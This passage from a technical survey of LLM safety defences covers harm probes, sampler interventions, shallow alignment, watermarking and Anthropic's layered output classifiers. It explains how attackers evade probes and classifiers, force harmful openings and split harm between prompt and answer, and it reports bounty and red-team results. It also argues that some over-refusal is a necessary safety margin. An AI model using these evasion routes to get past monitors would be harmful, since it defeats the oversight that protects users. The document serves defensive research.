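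Aziz and colleagues therefore let a probe control the hidden states. They trained it on the ten languages and adjusted it with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples from the target language. For each prompt, the system changes the hidden state at one layer:

$$h \leftarrow \begin{cases} h + \lambda v & \text{if the probe finds harm} \\ h - (h \cdot v) \, v & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $v$ is the harmfulness direction, with length 1, and $\lambda$ is a fixed strength taken from the scores in the well-resourced languages. The table gives averages over the six languages. Its last column shows how many of the harmful prompts that the model still did not refuse were missed by the probe.

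| Model | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused | Remaining failures missed by the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28.8% → 62.7% | 13.5% → 20.2% | 32.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 70.3% → 90.8% | 10.1% → 11.3% | 93.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.5% → 48.0% | 5.9% → 6.5% | 49.7% |

Across the three models, refusals of harmful prompts rose from 43.9% to 67.2%. General knowledge changed little, and delay increased by about 1–2%. The examples in the target language mattered most for Llama. When the probe was trained on only the ten original languages, Llama refused fewer harmful prompts than before.

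For two-thirds of Qwen's remaining failures, the probe flagged the prompt but the model answered it even with the added direction. A provider could avoid these failures by returning a stock refusal instead of the model's answer whenever the probe flags a prompt. This would prevent few of Gemma's failures, because the probe missed nearly all of them.

Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, dispute that the models still represent harmfulness in these languages. The harmless prompts that Aziz and colleagues used were plainly harmless, so a probe could have told them from the harmful ones by vocabulary or style. Balani and Panda trained probes on English and tested them on translations, first with unrelated harmless prompts and then with XSTest's harmless prompts that sound dangerous. The table shows how often the probe on Qwen2.5-7B scored a harmful prompt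 above a harmless one, where guessing would give 50%.

| Language | Unrelated harmless prompts | Harmless prompts that sound dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| English | 100.0% | 99.7% |
| Spanish | 100.0% | 99.0% |
| Hindi | 100.0% | 93.1% |
| Telugu | 99.8% | 79.1% |
| Swahili | 99.1% | 78.6% |
| Amharic | 97.7% | 56.1% |

The pattern was similar in a second model, Aya-Expanse-8B. Poor translation probably doesn't fully explain the drop, because the Telugu and Vietnamese prompts kept their meaning about equally well when translated back into English, yet the drop was 21 points for Telugu and 2 for Vietnamese. Results tended to be worse for languages whose text the tokenizer splits into more pieces, but nine languages are too few to separate the effect of tokenization from that of the amount of training text.

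The two studies are partly compatible. Some signal of harm remains, since Aziz and colleagues used it to restore refusals. But in Amharic it seems too weak to distinguish dangerous requests from those that only sound dangerous, at least for a probe trained on English alone. The small rise in refusals of harmless prompts in the earlier study may therefore understate how often such a system would block a pharmacist or a security researcher.

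In *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, Kompella and Mahajan (2026) studied what happens between detecting harm and refusing in Sarvam-30B, a reasoning model for English and the major Indian languages. The model's harm direction in the middle layers was nearly the same in English as in five Indian languages, with a cosine similarity of about 0.9. But the direction that distinguished refusals from answers was almost perpendicular to the harm direction, with a cosine of at most 0.10 at any layer. Refusals and answers differed most along this direction in the late layers. A hidden state can therefore move far along either the harm direction or the refusal direction while barely moving along the other.

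The link between the harm direction and refusal seems to build up as the model writes. When the researchers added the harm direction once, at layer 10, a refusal looked more likely at that layer, but the effect had disappeared by the last layer. When they added it again at every new token, the model refused 65% of the harmful prompts it had previously answered, and 4% of harmless ones. A random direction of the same size produced refusals in about 13% of the harmful cases. The uncertainty is considerable (50–78% for the 65% figure), and they tested this effect on only one model, which reasons at length before answering.

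If a provider trained a probe to predict whether the model will refuse, the probe would tend to pass the harmful requests that the model is about to answer by mistake. Training the probe to predict whether a request is harmful gives it a chance of catching them.

### Defences against evasion

Attackers can push a model's hidden states into patterns that a probe misses, and *Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models can evade simple probes in the same way when prompted. Developers have tried to make evasion harder by training probes on more varied attacks, requiring evidence over several tokens, and adding a text classifier that makes different mistakes from the probe. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) also looks for consistency across stretches of text.

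None of these methods has solved the problem. The rolling attention probe for Gemini missed 2.4% of harmful requests in well-known jailbreak formats but 42% of those that another model had rewritten as stories. Gemini 2.5 Flash, reading the text itself, missed 21%. Kramár and colleagues say their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

Alfano and colleagues trained their probe on a large volume of automated attacks, and their result looks better. When they replayed successful attacks on Beam that an outside company's automated attacker had found, the probe cut the share of attempts that succeeded without an alarm from 8.27% to 0.56%. At least one attack still got through for 16 of the 88 kinds of harmful behaviour tested, down from 77. The attacker had developed these attacks against Beam without the probe, so the test doesn't measure how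 many more would succeed if an attacker could see which attempts set off the alarm.

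## The sampler

A probe can signal that an answer is turning harmful, but another part of the system has to act on the signal. The sampler is well placed to do this because it picks every token, so it can respond as soon as the next one. It can also rule a token out completely, whereas softmax gives every token a nonzero probability.

### Changing the scores

A provider can add a fixed number to a token's logit before softmax. A positive number makes the token more likely, a negative number makes it less likely, and minus infinity bans it. At each step, software that restricts output to a grammar bans every token that could not continue a valid output, such as a well-formed database query. The output then always has the right form, but a valid data file can still contain harmful instructions. A grammar limits the content tightly only when it allows very few answers, such as "yes" and "no".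 A strict grammar can also leave the model no way to refuse, so its designer should make a refusal one of the valid outputs.

Score mixing brings in a second, more cautious model with the same vocabulary. Both models read the same text, and the sampler combines their logits for each token $t$:

$$z_t^{\text{mix}} = (1 - \alpha) \, z_t^{\text{main}} + \alpha \, z_t^{\text{safe}}$$

The weight $\alpha$ sets how much the safer model counts. In the three-token vocabulary from earlier, suppose the main model is about to comply and the safer model is about to refuse.

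| Scores used | Logits | refuse | comply | other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main model | 0, 2, 0 | 0.11 | 0.79 | 0.11 |
| Safer model | 2, 0, -2 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Mix with $\alpha$ = 0.5 | 1, 1, -1 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.06 |
| Mix with $\alpha$ = 0.75 | 1.5, 0.5, -1.5 | 0.71 | 0.26 | 0.04 |

A larger $\alpha$ makes a refusal more likely, but it also makes harmless answers more like those of the safer model, which is often less capable or more prone to refuse. SafeDecoding, a method from 2024, therefore mixes the scores only for the first few tokens of an answer.

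### Why banned words do little

If the sampler bans "comply" in the first row of the table, the probabilities of the other two tokens each rise to 0.5. "Other" might well begin a harmful answer in different words. In a real vocabulary, much of the freed probability goes to synonyms, alternative spellings and other ways of splitting the same word into tokens. A ban list long enough to cover them all would also block harmless text, such as history lessons and bath bomb recipes.

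Harm also usually depends on the whole answer. The steps of a dangerous procedure may consist mostly of words like "heat", "filter" and "wait". To produce only harmless answers while otherwise keeping the model's preferences, the sampler would have to choose token $t$ at position $k$ with probability

$$p(t \mid y_{<k}, \text{harmless}) \propto p(t \mid y_{<k}) \, V(y_{<k}, t)$$

where $y_{<k}$ is the answer so far and $V$ is the chance that the finished answer will be harmless if $t$ comes next. Suppose $V$ is 1 for "refuse", 0.1 for "comply" and 0.5 for "other". The main model's probabilities then become about 0.45, 0.33 and 0.22.

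Calculating $V$ exactly would require summing over every possible continuation, so designers estimate it with a reward model, a network trained to score text. *TrajGuard* (2026) describes a related method, ShieldHead, which attaches a small safety classifier to the output layer and removes high-risk candidates at each step. These estimates are least reliable early in an answer, when the same words could still begin a harmless one.

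A sampler can delete the latest tokens once the answer has clearly gone wrong and try again from an earlier point. The provider then has to delay showing some of the text, since it can't take back what the user has already read. Trying again may also produce much the same answer unless the sampler changes something, for instance by inserting the start of a refusal.

### What these methods cost

Running a second model can take little extra computation if that model is small. *Anchored Decoding* (2026) mixes the scores of Llama 3.1 70B with those of a 1.8-billion-parameter model to reduce copying of copyrighted text. The second model adds about 2.6% to the arithmetic, but generation is about 1.1 times slower because the system has to combine two sets of scores at every token.

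*DeepGuard* (2026) reports that CoSec, which uses two models to write more secure code, made generation two to three times slower. DeepGuard's own method calculates a single correction from the prompt and uses it throughout generation, which takes almost no extra time. But because the correction is fixed in advance, it can't adjust to what the model goes on to write.

Checking the answer during generation takes time too. In *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via In-Decoding Safety-Awareness Probing* (2026), generation took 1.12 to 1.48 times as long, depending on how often the system checked. *Steering Multimodal Large Language Models Decoding for Context-Aware Safety* (2025) reports 1.15 to 1.24 times as long for a method that adds a separate judge. The baseline in that comparison already includes the method's altered sampling, so the slowdown relative to an ordinary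 model could be larger.

A guardrail that adds little delay can still over-refuse. The one in *Gradient-Controlled Decoding* (2026) delayed the first token by an average of 15 milliseconds, but its false-positive rate on ToxicChat, a set of real user conversations, was between 12% and 15% for three sizes of Qwen3.

### Safety in the first few tokens

A bad start is especially dangerous because much of a model's safety training takes effect at the start. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, measured this by comparing two chat models with the base models they came from. They took 330 harmful requests, paired each with a harmful answer, and calculated how much the two models' predictions differed at each position $k$ of that answer:

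$$D_k = \sum_v p_{\text{aligned}}(v \mid x, y_{<k}) \, \log \frac{p_{\text{aligned}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}{p_{\text{base}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}$$

Here $x$ is the request and $v$ runs over the vocabulary. For both Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, the difference was large over the first few tokens of a harmful answer and much smaller afterwards, when the chat model predicted the continuation much as the base model did.

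A second test began the base models' answers with refusal openings such as "I cannot". This reduced the Llama base model's rate of harmful answers from 68.6% to between 2% and 16%, even though the model had no safety training. Safety training can therefore achieve most of its effect by making a few opening words more likely.

Qi and colleagues suggest that ordinary training does little to teach a model more than this. People who write example answers don't write ones that begin with harmful instructions and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that nearly always opens with a refusal almost never produces the harmful openings that training would need to penalise.

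Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) add a mathematical reason in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*. A base model can already continue a refusal once it has begun, so training on the later tokens changes it little. The gradient formula from the discussion of refusal training illustrates this. The push towards "refuse" has a length of about 0.76 at the final hidden state (1, 1), where refusing and complying are equally likely, but only about 0.01 at (5, 0), where "refuse" already has a probability of 0.99. The proof assumes that the base model becomes almost certain of each later token. In the measurements, the probabilities rose sharply after the opening but levelled off around 0.5, so the real effect is probably weaker than the proof implies.

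### Training a model to recover

As a remedy, Qi and colleagues tried training the model to interrupt a harmful answer with a refusal. They used 256 harmful requests, each paired with a harmful answer and a refusal. Half of the time, they trained the model to refuse immediately. Otherwise, they gave it the first 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer and trained it to refuse from there. They also trained it on ordinary requests paired with its own earlier answers, which helped preserve its usefulness. The table shows the attack success rate on Llama-2-7B-Chat before and after this training.

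| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Answer starts with 5 harmful tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Answer starts with 40 harmful tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Varied sampler settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Automatically optimised jailbreak prompts | 36.5% | 18.4% |

The training reduced quality slightly, with the model's win rate against a reference model falling from 51.8% to 49.5%. It gave less protection against harmful fine-tuning. To address this, Qi and colleagues proposed limiting how much fine-tuning could change the probabilities of the first few tokens, as an alternative to anchoring the final hidden state.

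Later work has made safety training reach further into the answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) trained models in stages and measured how strongly they avoided the tokens of harmful answers. Between token positions 20 and 100, this measure averaged 9.0, compared with 3.3 for standard training. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains the model to assess the request and commit to a decision before it replies. This spreads the effect of training over the assessment instead of the first words of a refusal.

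Extending protection further into the answer doesn't fully solve the problem. Lyu and colleagues found that a short stretch of harmful text can turn the answer harmful again, even after a long refusal. They argue that a model should learn to recover at any position, and their first attempt at such training improved robustness. The original finding may also not apply to every model. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, concludes that the evidence supports it only for selected models and settings, and doesn't show that safety as a whole is a filter added on top.

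### Prompting the model to reassess

Partway through an answer, a provider can also insert the special tokens that normally open the assistant's turn in a chat. During safety training, refusals usually come straight after these tokens. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) inserted them into the middle of harmful answers, and the model often reconsidered and refused.

The ADA method has two versions. In the first, the system pauses at regular intervals, for example every 100 tokens, and makes a temporary copy of the conversation. It inserts the special tokens into the copy and lets the model write up to 20 more. If the new tokens contain a refusal, the system shows it to the user and stops. Otherwise it discards the copy and continues the original answer. This version needs no training.

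The second version also inserts the tokens but generates no text. A linear probe reads the hidden state at one of the inserted tokens and classifies the answer so far. These probes were over 99.5% accurate on new examples and consistently did better than probes that read the latest token of the answer. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the inserted tokens accumulate evidence of harm from all the preceding text. This evidence grows with the answer, so a prompt that looks ambiguous at the start may be easy to classify a few hundred tokens into the answer.

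Claude Sonnet 4 was a demanding test because it already kept refusing after longer harmful openings than most models did. But without ADA, it refused less than 25% of harmful requests from AdvBench once the first 100 tokens of a harmful answer were in place. With the first version of ADA, it refused over 95%, even after 500 tokens. Across four test sets and openings of up to 2,500 tokens, ADA kept the refusal rate at 90% or more, while without ADA it fell to between 0 and 15%. The researchers couldn't test the probe on Claude because its hidden states aren't public.

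The table compares four ways of checking an answer from Gemma-2-9B. The first results column gives the range over the four test sets, and the second gives the average over four kinds of jailbreak on AdvBench. XSTest is the set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous.

| Check | Refusals after 500 harmful tokens | Jailbreak success | XSTest prompts wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model whether its answer is harmful | 95.0–99.2% | 0.5% | 20.6% |
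| Llama Guard 4, a separate classifier | 91.0–94.9% | 9.0% | 1.3% |
| ADA, reading the model's new text | 79.2–93.6% | 19.5% | 6.2% |
| ADA, using a probe | 99.7–100% | 2.0% | 0.4% |

Without a check, Gemma refused at most 1.3% of requests after 500 harmful tokens, and 76.5% of jailbreaks succeeded. A version trained to recover, as Qi and colleagues proposed, refused 47–61% of requests, but 62.5% of jailbreaks still succeeded. On seven ordinary benchmarks, in subjects such as mathematics, coding and general knowledge, the ADA probe wrongly flagged at most 1.8% of answers.

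The XSTest figures count only the flags that a check raises. Gemma itself refuses 14.0% of these prompts, and adding the probe raises the refusal rate by at most 0.4 percentage points.

The near-perfect results after forced openings may also partly reflect the choice of data. The harmful answers used to train the probe and the harmful openings in the test both came from a GPT model that the researchers had fine-tuned to misbehave, so the probe could have learned something about that model's style. This can't explain the jailbreak results, because there the guarded model wrote the harmful text itself. Another classifier, Granite Guardian, did slightly better than the probe on those jailbreaks, with an attack success rate of 0.5%.

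The first version of ADA depends heavily on the model's existing safety training. On Ministral-8B, 60% of jailbreaks still succeeded against it, compared with 2% against the probe. Fine-tuning can weaken the probe. After 1,000 steps of harmless fine-tuning of Gemma, the probe still caught more than 99% of harmful answers with 100-token openings, but the success rate of one kind of jailbreak rose from 2% to 44%.

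Each probe check takes about 25 milliseconds and uses 2–3 MB of memory, however long the answer is, because it reuses the model's stored calculations. A separate classifier of similar size to the model took almost 500 milliseconds and used 938 MB to check a 10,000-token answer. Checking a 300-token answer every 25 tokens would add about 0.3 seconds if the model waited for each check. The first version takes more computation because it can generate 20 extra tokens for every 100 in the answer. With either version, some harmful text may reach the user before the next check.

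### Watermarks

Watermarking uses the sampler to mark a model's text, which can help people trace the text back to an AI system. It doesn't stop the model from writing anything harmful. SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024, watermarks text by changing the source of the randomness used to choose each token.

In a simplified version, the sampler draws two candidate tokens from the model's probabilities. A secret key and the last few tokens determine whether each candidate is marked 0 or 1. The sampler picks a candidate marked 1 over one marked 0, and picks at random if the marks are the same. The marks are effectively random, so over many contexts each token is as likely as it would be without them. But anyone with the key can recalculate the marks and find more 1s than chance would produce.

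Suppose two words, such as "overcast" and "grey", are equally likely. The chosen word then has a mark of 1 about 62.5% of the time, compared with 50% in ordinary text. Over 200 such choices, the average count of 1s would be 125 instead of 100, and chance typically moves the count by about 7. If only one word can come next, both candidates are the same and the watermark can't affect the choice. Short, factual or exact text, including most code, is therefore harder to identify.

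Watermarking seems to have very little effect on quality. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) describes a test in which Google watermarked part of Gemini's live traffic and found no significant change in users' ratings. People who compared marked and unmarked answers side by side saw no difference either. Anthropic uses a version of the same method and reports a negligible effect on speed. InfoQ (2026) describes Claude's watermark as a small boost to the logits of a secret "green list" of tokens, which would slightly alter the model's preferences, but Anthropic says that only the source of randomness changes.

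European law turned watermarking from an experiment into a standard feature in 2026. Since August 2, the EU's AI Act has required providers to mark AI-generated content. Under a voluntary code of practice, text of 200 tokens or more should carry an imperceptible watermark, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's publication. Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude’s output worldwide*. Anthropic watermarks Claude's text worldwide and extended the mark to several older models in November. Its detector is still in private preview for groups such as regulators, journalists and researchers.

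*OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that OpenAI's system, textGrain, covers eligible ChatGPT and Codex users in the EU, and that business customers elsewhere can opt in. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) gives its detection rate as about 80% for 200-token passages, with a target of 1% false alarms. At those rates, if 50 of 1,000 essays came from ChatGPT unedited, the detector would catch about 40 of them and wrongly flag nine or ten others. Changing a quarter of the words lowers the detection rate to 17%. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* calls text watermarking an early technology with significant limitations.

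### Who controls the sampler

A provider runs the sampler on its own machines, so a chat user can't skip these measures. Many providers, however, let business customers change some sampler settings, and these can affect safety. The most familiar setting is temperature, $T$, which divides every logit before softmax:

$$p_t = \frac{e^{z_t / T}}{\sum_s e^{z_s / T}}$$

With the logits 2, 0 and -2 from the safer model above, the probability of refusing is 0.98 at a temperature of 0.5, 0.87 at 1 and 0.67 at 2. Safety training and testing at one temperature therefore don't guarantee the same behaviour at another. The provider can test every combination of sampler settings it allows, or stop letting users change them.

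Anthropic has increasingly done the latter. OpenRouter, a service that routes requests between models, notes that Claude Opus 4.7 ignores temperature and two other sampler settings. Agno's *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026), a release note from a software company, says that Claude models from version 4.6 on don't let customers write the beginning of the model's answer. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) say that Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October, can return an error when customers try to change those settings or write the beginning of an answer. Newer Claude models therefore lack the feature used to force openings in the Sonnet 4 test, although a jailbreak prompt may still get a model to start a harmful answer by itself.

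The watermark is also more dependable when customers can change fewer sampling settings. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* says that six older models may not carry it reliably when a customer changes the temperature or a related setting.

Someone who holds the weights can run a different sampler and choose the first words of every answer. Of the measures in this section, only training a model to recover from a bad start comes with the weights, and further fine-tuning can undo it. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, 50 steps of harmless fine-tuning cut such a model's refusal rate after 100 harmful tokens from 90% to 10%.

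## Classifiers on the output

An output classifier needs only the text that the guarded model produces. A provider can add one to a finished model without changing the weights, and can retrain it when someone finds a way past it. Anthropic has published four designs under the name Constitutional Classifiers. It replaced the original after further testing exposed weaknesses, and developed the last two mainly to reduce the classifiers' computation.

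### From written rules to a classifier

In 2025, Sharma and colleagues started from written rules about what the classifiers should block and allow. They called these rules a constitution, although it is separate from the one that describes how Claude should behave. For chemical weapons, the rules blocked help with acquiring, purifying or mass-producing restricted chemicals. They allowed explanations of common medicines, household chemicals and school chemistry. The list of allowed subjects was essential for limiting over-refusal, presumably because a classifier trained only on dangerous chemistry can learn to treat all chemistry as dangerous.

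A language model without safety training then wrote prompts for each category, along with harmful and harmless answers. The researchers translated and reworded these examples, combined them with known jailbreak techniques, and used a model to generate new attacks. They also added harmless conversations collected from contractors. To cover a new danger, a developer can change the rules and generate new data without waiting for examples of real attempts.

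The system had two classifiers. One read the prompt before the model answered. The other read the answer as the model wrote it, and at every token predicted whether the complete answer would be harmful. Its training loss was

$$L = \lambda L_{\text{text}} + \sum_{k=1}^{T} \ell(y, p_k), \qquad p_k = \max_{j \le k} \sigma(z_j)$$

Here $z_j$ is the raw score at token $j$, $T$ is the length of the answer, $y$ is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for a harmless one, and $\ell$ is the usual classification loss. $L_{\text{text}}$ is the ordinary next-token prediction loss, which helps keep the classifier from overfitting its labels.

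Because the prediction at each token is the maximum probability so far, it can rise during an answer but never fall. If the raw scores at three tokens correspond to probabilities of 0.1, 0.7 and 0.3, the predictions are 0.1, 0.7 and 0.7. This matches how the system is used, since a lower score at the third token makes no difference once the service has cut off the answer at the second. Sharma and colleagues found that training with the maximum worked better than treating each token separately.

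### The first tests

An early version, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was very hard to get past. The researchers invited 405 people to try to get answers to ten dangerous questions and offered up to $15,000. After an estimated 3,000 hours or more, only the participant who had benefited from the implementation error had answers to all ten with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's. But this version also refused far too many harmless requests for a real product. The later system, which raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7%, used classifiers built on the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku.

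Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a public challenge against another early version, with eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, only four answered all eight. Each of the four needed at least 33 hours, and the average was 50. Even with a strategy that had worked on seven questions, the eighth took at least another three hours of active effort.

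These tests concentrate on universal jailbreaks because Anthropic thinks a person with only basic scientific training would probably need dozens of detailed, correct answers over weeks or months to build a weapon. One leaked answer would be of limited use. If that assumption is wrong, the tests measure the wrong thing, and Anthropic acknowledges that its protection is weaker against threats that need only a little guidance. The classifiers it deployed in 2025 were also smaller than those in the challenge and set to raise fewer false alarms, so they may have been easier to bypass.

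### Why two separate judgments failed

Cunningham and colleagues tested the two-classifier design further and found a weakness in judging the prompt and the answer separately. Attackers used prompts that looked harmless until the model started to act on them, and obtained answers that looked harmless to a reader who hadn't seen the prompt. Some of these answers made no sense without the prompt, so better training of the output classifier alone would not have helped.

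Evading the classifiers in these ways also made the model less accurate. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% of the questions in GPQA Diamond correctly, but it answered only 32.3% correctly under one evasion technique and 49% under another. Guessing would score 25%, so the first technique removed about 85% of the model's advantage over guessing and the second removed about half.

This loss is an obstacle for a novice, who can't tell which answers are wrong. But the large difference between the two techniques suggests that attackers could find others with a smaller loss. The loss may also protect less as models improve, because a weakened version of a strong model can still be more capable than an older model at full strength.

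The public challenge gives further evidence that jailbroken answers lose detail. On seven of the eight questions, an unguarded model's answers contained more of the expected details than the successful jailbreaks did. On one question, the unguarded model averaged 8.6 points and the jailbreaks averaged 5.1. However, the pass mark for that question was 5, and participants moved on as soon as they reached it, so they might have extracted more if the scoring had rewarded it.

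### Reading the prompt and the answer together

Cunningham and colleagues replaced the separate classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer alongside the prompt. It first judges the prompt alone, then judges each new batch of tokens in the context of the whole conversation as the model writes. The system stores its earlier calculations to avoid reprocessing the conversation each time.

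The classifier needed no special training. The researchers took an input classifier of the existing kind and gave it the answer as well. It used about 50% more computation than the two separate classifiers together, because a model the size of Claude Haiku, rather than a smaller one, now processed every answer.

Paid testers found two high-risk vulnerabilities in 226,000 attempts on the new system, compared with 13 in 695,000 on the old one. At the old rate, 226,000 attempts would produce about four on average, but two or fewer roughly a fifth of the time, so the lower rate is weak evidence on its own that the new system is harder to break. The time testers spent also suggests that it is. Four of the 13 vulnerabilities in the old system worked on all eight questions, and testers reported taking an average of 27 hours to find them. Only one in the new system worked on all eight, and it took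 100 hours to find.

The two systems guarded different models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4. The researchers think this matters little, because earlier tests showed that robustness depends mainly on the classifiers.

### What a cascade costs

Nearly all traffic is harmless, so running an expensive classifier on every exchange wastes most of its work. A cascade runs a cheap classifier on everything and passes only suspicious exchanges to the expensive one. Its average cost per exchange is

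$$C = c_1 + e \, c_2$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are the costs of the cheap and expensive classifiers and $e$ is the share of traffic that the cheap one passes on.

Cunningham and colleagues fine-tuned Claude Haiku 4.5 as the larger classifier and used an internal model about a third of its size as the smaller one. The smaller classifier read every exchange and passed about 10% of traffic to the larger one. If the larger classifier uses 1 unit of compute per exchange, the cascade uses 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units. The smaller classifier accounts for 77% of that because it reads everything. Passing on half as much traffic would lower the total only to 0.38, while halving the smaller classifier's compute would lower it to 0.27.

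Total computation fell by a factor of 5.4 compared with the single exchange classifier. Newer classifier models and better engineering contributed more to this reduction than the cascade did. Without the cascade, the updated version of the more compute-intensive classifier used about a third as much computation as its predecessor. Multiplying that threefold reduction by the cascade's reduction gives a factor of nearly 7, not 5.4, so these component figures must be approximate.

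A cascade can block an attack only if both the first classifier, which uses little computation, and the second, which uses more, catch it. If the first flags 99% of attacks and the second catches 95% of the attacks it receives, the system stops about 94%. The researchers therefore set the first classifier to flag the vast majority of attacks in their internal data. They accepted many false alarms because a false alarm at this stage only uses some extra computation, and the user never notices it. In live use the system refused 0.036% of traffic, and the second classifier cleared all but about one in 280 of the exchanges it received.

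In the bounty programme, testers found five high-risk vulnerabilities in 569,000 attempts, almost exactly the rate for the single exchange classifier. None of the five produced answers to all eight questions as detailed as an unguarded model's. But experts working outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for this system, using automated tools and substantial effort. A good result in a bounty programme can therefore depend as much on who took part and how hard they tried as on the strength of the defence.

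### The production system of January 2026

Because the first classifier used most of the compute, Cunningham and colleagues replaced it with a probe on the hidden states of the guarded model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which adds almost no compute. With $c_1$ close to zero and 5.5% of traffic passed on, the compute required falls to about 0.055 units, roughly an eighth of the previous cascade's 0.43. They measured almost the same saving.

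The probe also contributes to the final decision. For exchanges that reach the text classifier, the system combines the two scores:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55 \, z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45 \, z_{\text{classifier}}$$

Suppose the system blocks any exchange with a combined score above zero. If an attack lowers the text classifier's score to -2 but the probe's score is 3, the combined score is 0.75 and the system still blocks the exchange. An attacker therefore has to lower the probe's score too.

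The table compares the four designs. The computation is relative to the researchers' own version of the system with separate input and output classifiers.

| System | Relative computation | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Attempts | Vulnerabilities per thousand attempts | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
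| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Production system | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The fall in computation is by far the clearest improvement. The counts are too small to rank the three newer systems by robustness. Together, they received nearly 60% of the attempts but had only eight of the 21 vulnerabilities. If all four systems were equally robust, the newer ones would have so few vulnerabilities only about 4% or 5% of the time, so they are probably more robust than the old one.

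Changes in the bounty programme complicate the comparison. For the last two systems, the researchers gave testers practice questions with their marking schemes, raised the top reward to $35,000 and replaced four of the eight target questions. Most of these changes should have helped the attackers, so the low counts are slightly more impressive. Testers took 30 hours, out of an estimated 1,736 hours of testing, to find the one vulnerability in the production system, and it didn't work on all eight questions.

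The refusal rates were measured in different periods, so the rise from 0.036% to 0.050% could reflect different users as well as a different design. About one in 110 of the exchanges the probe forwarded ended in a refusal.

### Screening by topic

OpenAI has also used a two-stage design. Cunningham and colleagues describe the version in OpenAI's 2025 documentation for ChatGPT agent and GPT-5, where a fast classifier checks whether a conversation is about biology. If it is, a second classifier that uses more compute checks whether it is dangerous. Anthropic's first stage looked for jailbreak attempts instead.

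Recognising a topic is easier than recognising an attack, and it forces an attacker to hide the subject of the conversation as well as its purpose. But harmless questions, such as those about biology homework, also trigger the classifier that uses more compute. This may be acceptable for a general chat service, because most of its conversations are about something else. A company that served mainly laboratories would save almost no compute.

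Anthropic now uses a similar system for cybersecurity, according to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1. A probe screens all traffic and sends anything it flags as cybersecurity-related to a trained language model. The outputs of the probe and the model together determine whether the conversation is blocked. Anthropic weighted the training data towards long tasks by AI agents, since it expects large-scale abuse to take that form, and repeatedly added new attacks from automated testers.

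On most interfaces, a blocked cybersecurity request goes to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, so a false alarm gives the user a weaker answer instead of none. In Anthropic's tests of hacking ability, the classifiers fired so consistently that Fable 5.1 performed almost exactly like Opus 4.8. The safeguard therefore depends on whether Opus 4.8 was correctly judged safe enough to release.

Outside testers had little success against this system. Trajectory Labs sent more than 6,500 requests over about 74 hours and got no complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. In four sessions, its testers produced one by combining material from Fable 5.1 with essential help from a less capable model. An automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan tried 200 questions that were either harmful or dual-use (having both legitimate and harmful purposes). It obtained useful information on two, both dual-use.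 These were contracted tests that Anthropic itself reported, and 74 hours is short compared with the campaigns against the earlier classifiers.

### A new classifier in July 2026

Soon after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, it had a chance to show how quickly it could repair a classifier. Anthropic's bug bounty before the launch had produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours, although the UK AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief initial test. After the launch, researchers at Amazon found a way to make the model identify software vulnerabilities that its safeguards should have kept it from looking for. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

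On June 12 the US government responded with export controls that restricted foreign nationals' access to the model. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. It restored access on July 1 with an additional classifier, which Anthropic says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases.

That figure covers one known technique and doesn't measure attacks that nobody has reported yet. Still, Anthropic made the repair in less than three weeks by training a new classifier. In 2025 the company expected that it could often adjust its classifiers within one to ten days of learning about a weakness. Changing what Fable 5 itself had learned would have risked altering its behaviour on unrelated tasks.

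Anthropic disputes that the bypass was dangerous. In its tests, less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the same demonstration, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. It attributes this to the safety margin, the band of probably harmless requests that the classifiers block on purpose. A minor bypass gives an attacker access to that band but not to anything seriously harmful. If this is right, robustness requires some over-refusal, and a developer who removed all of it would also remove the buffer around dangerous requests.

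The argument is plausible, but Anthropic had a strong interest in showing that the incident was minor. The new classifier also produced more false alarms in routine coding.

### Security work that the classifiers block

Some blocks on legitimate work are mistakes, while others are deliberate. Anthropic divides cybersecurity requests to Fable 5 into four categories:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
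|---|---|---|
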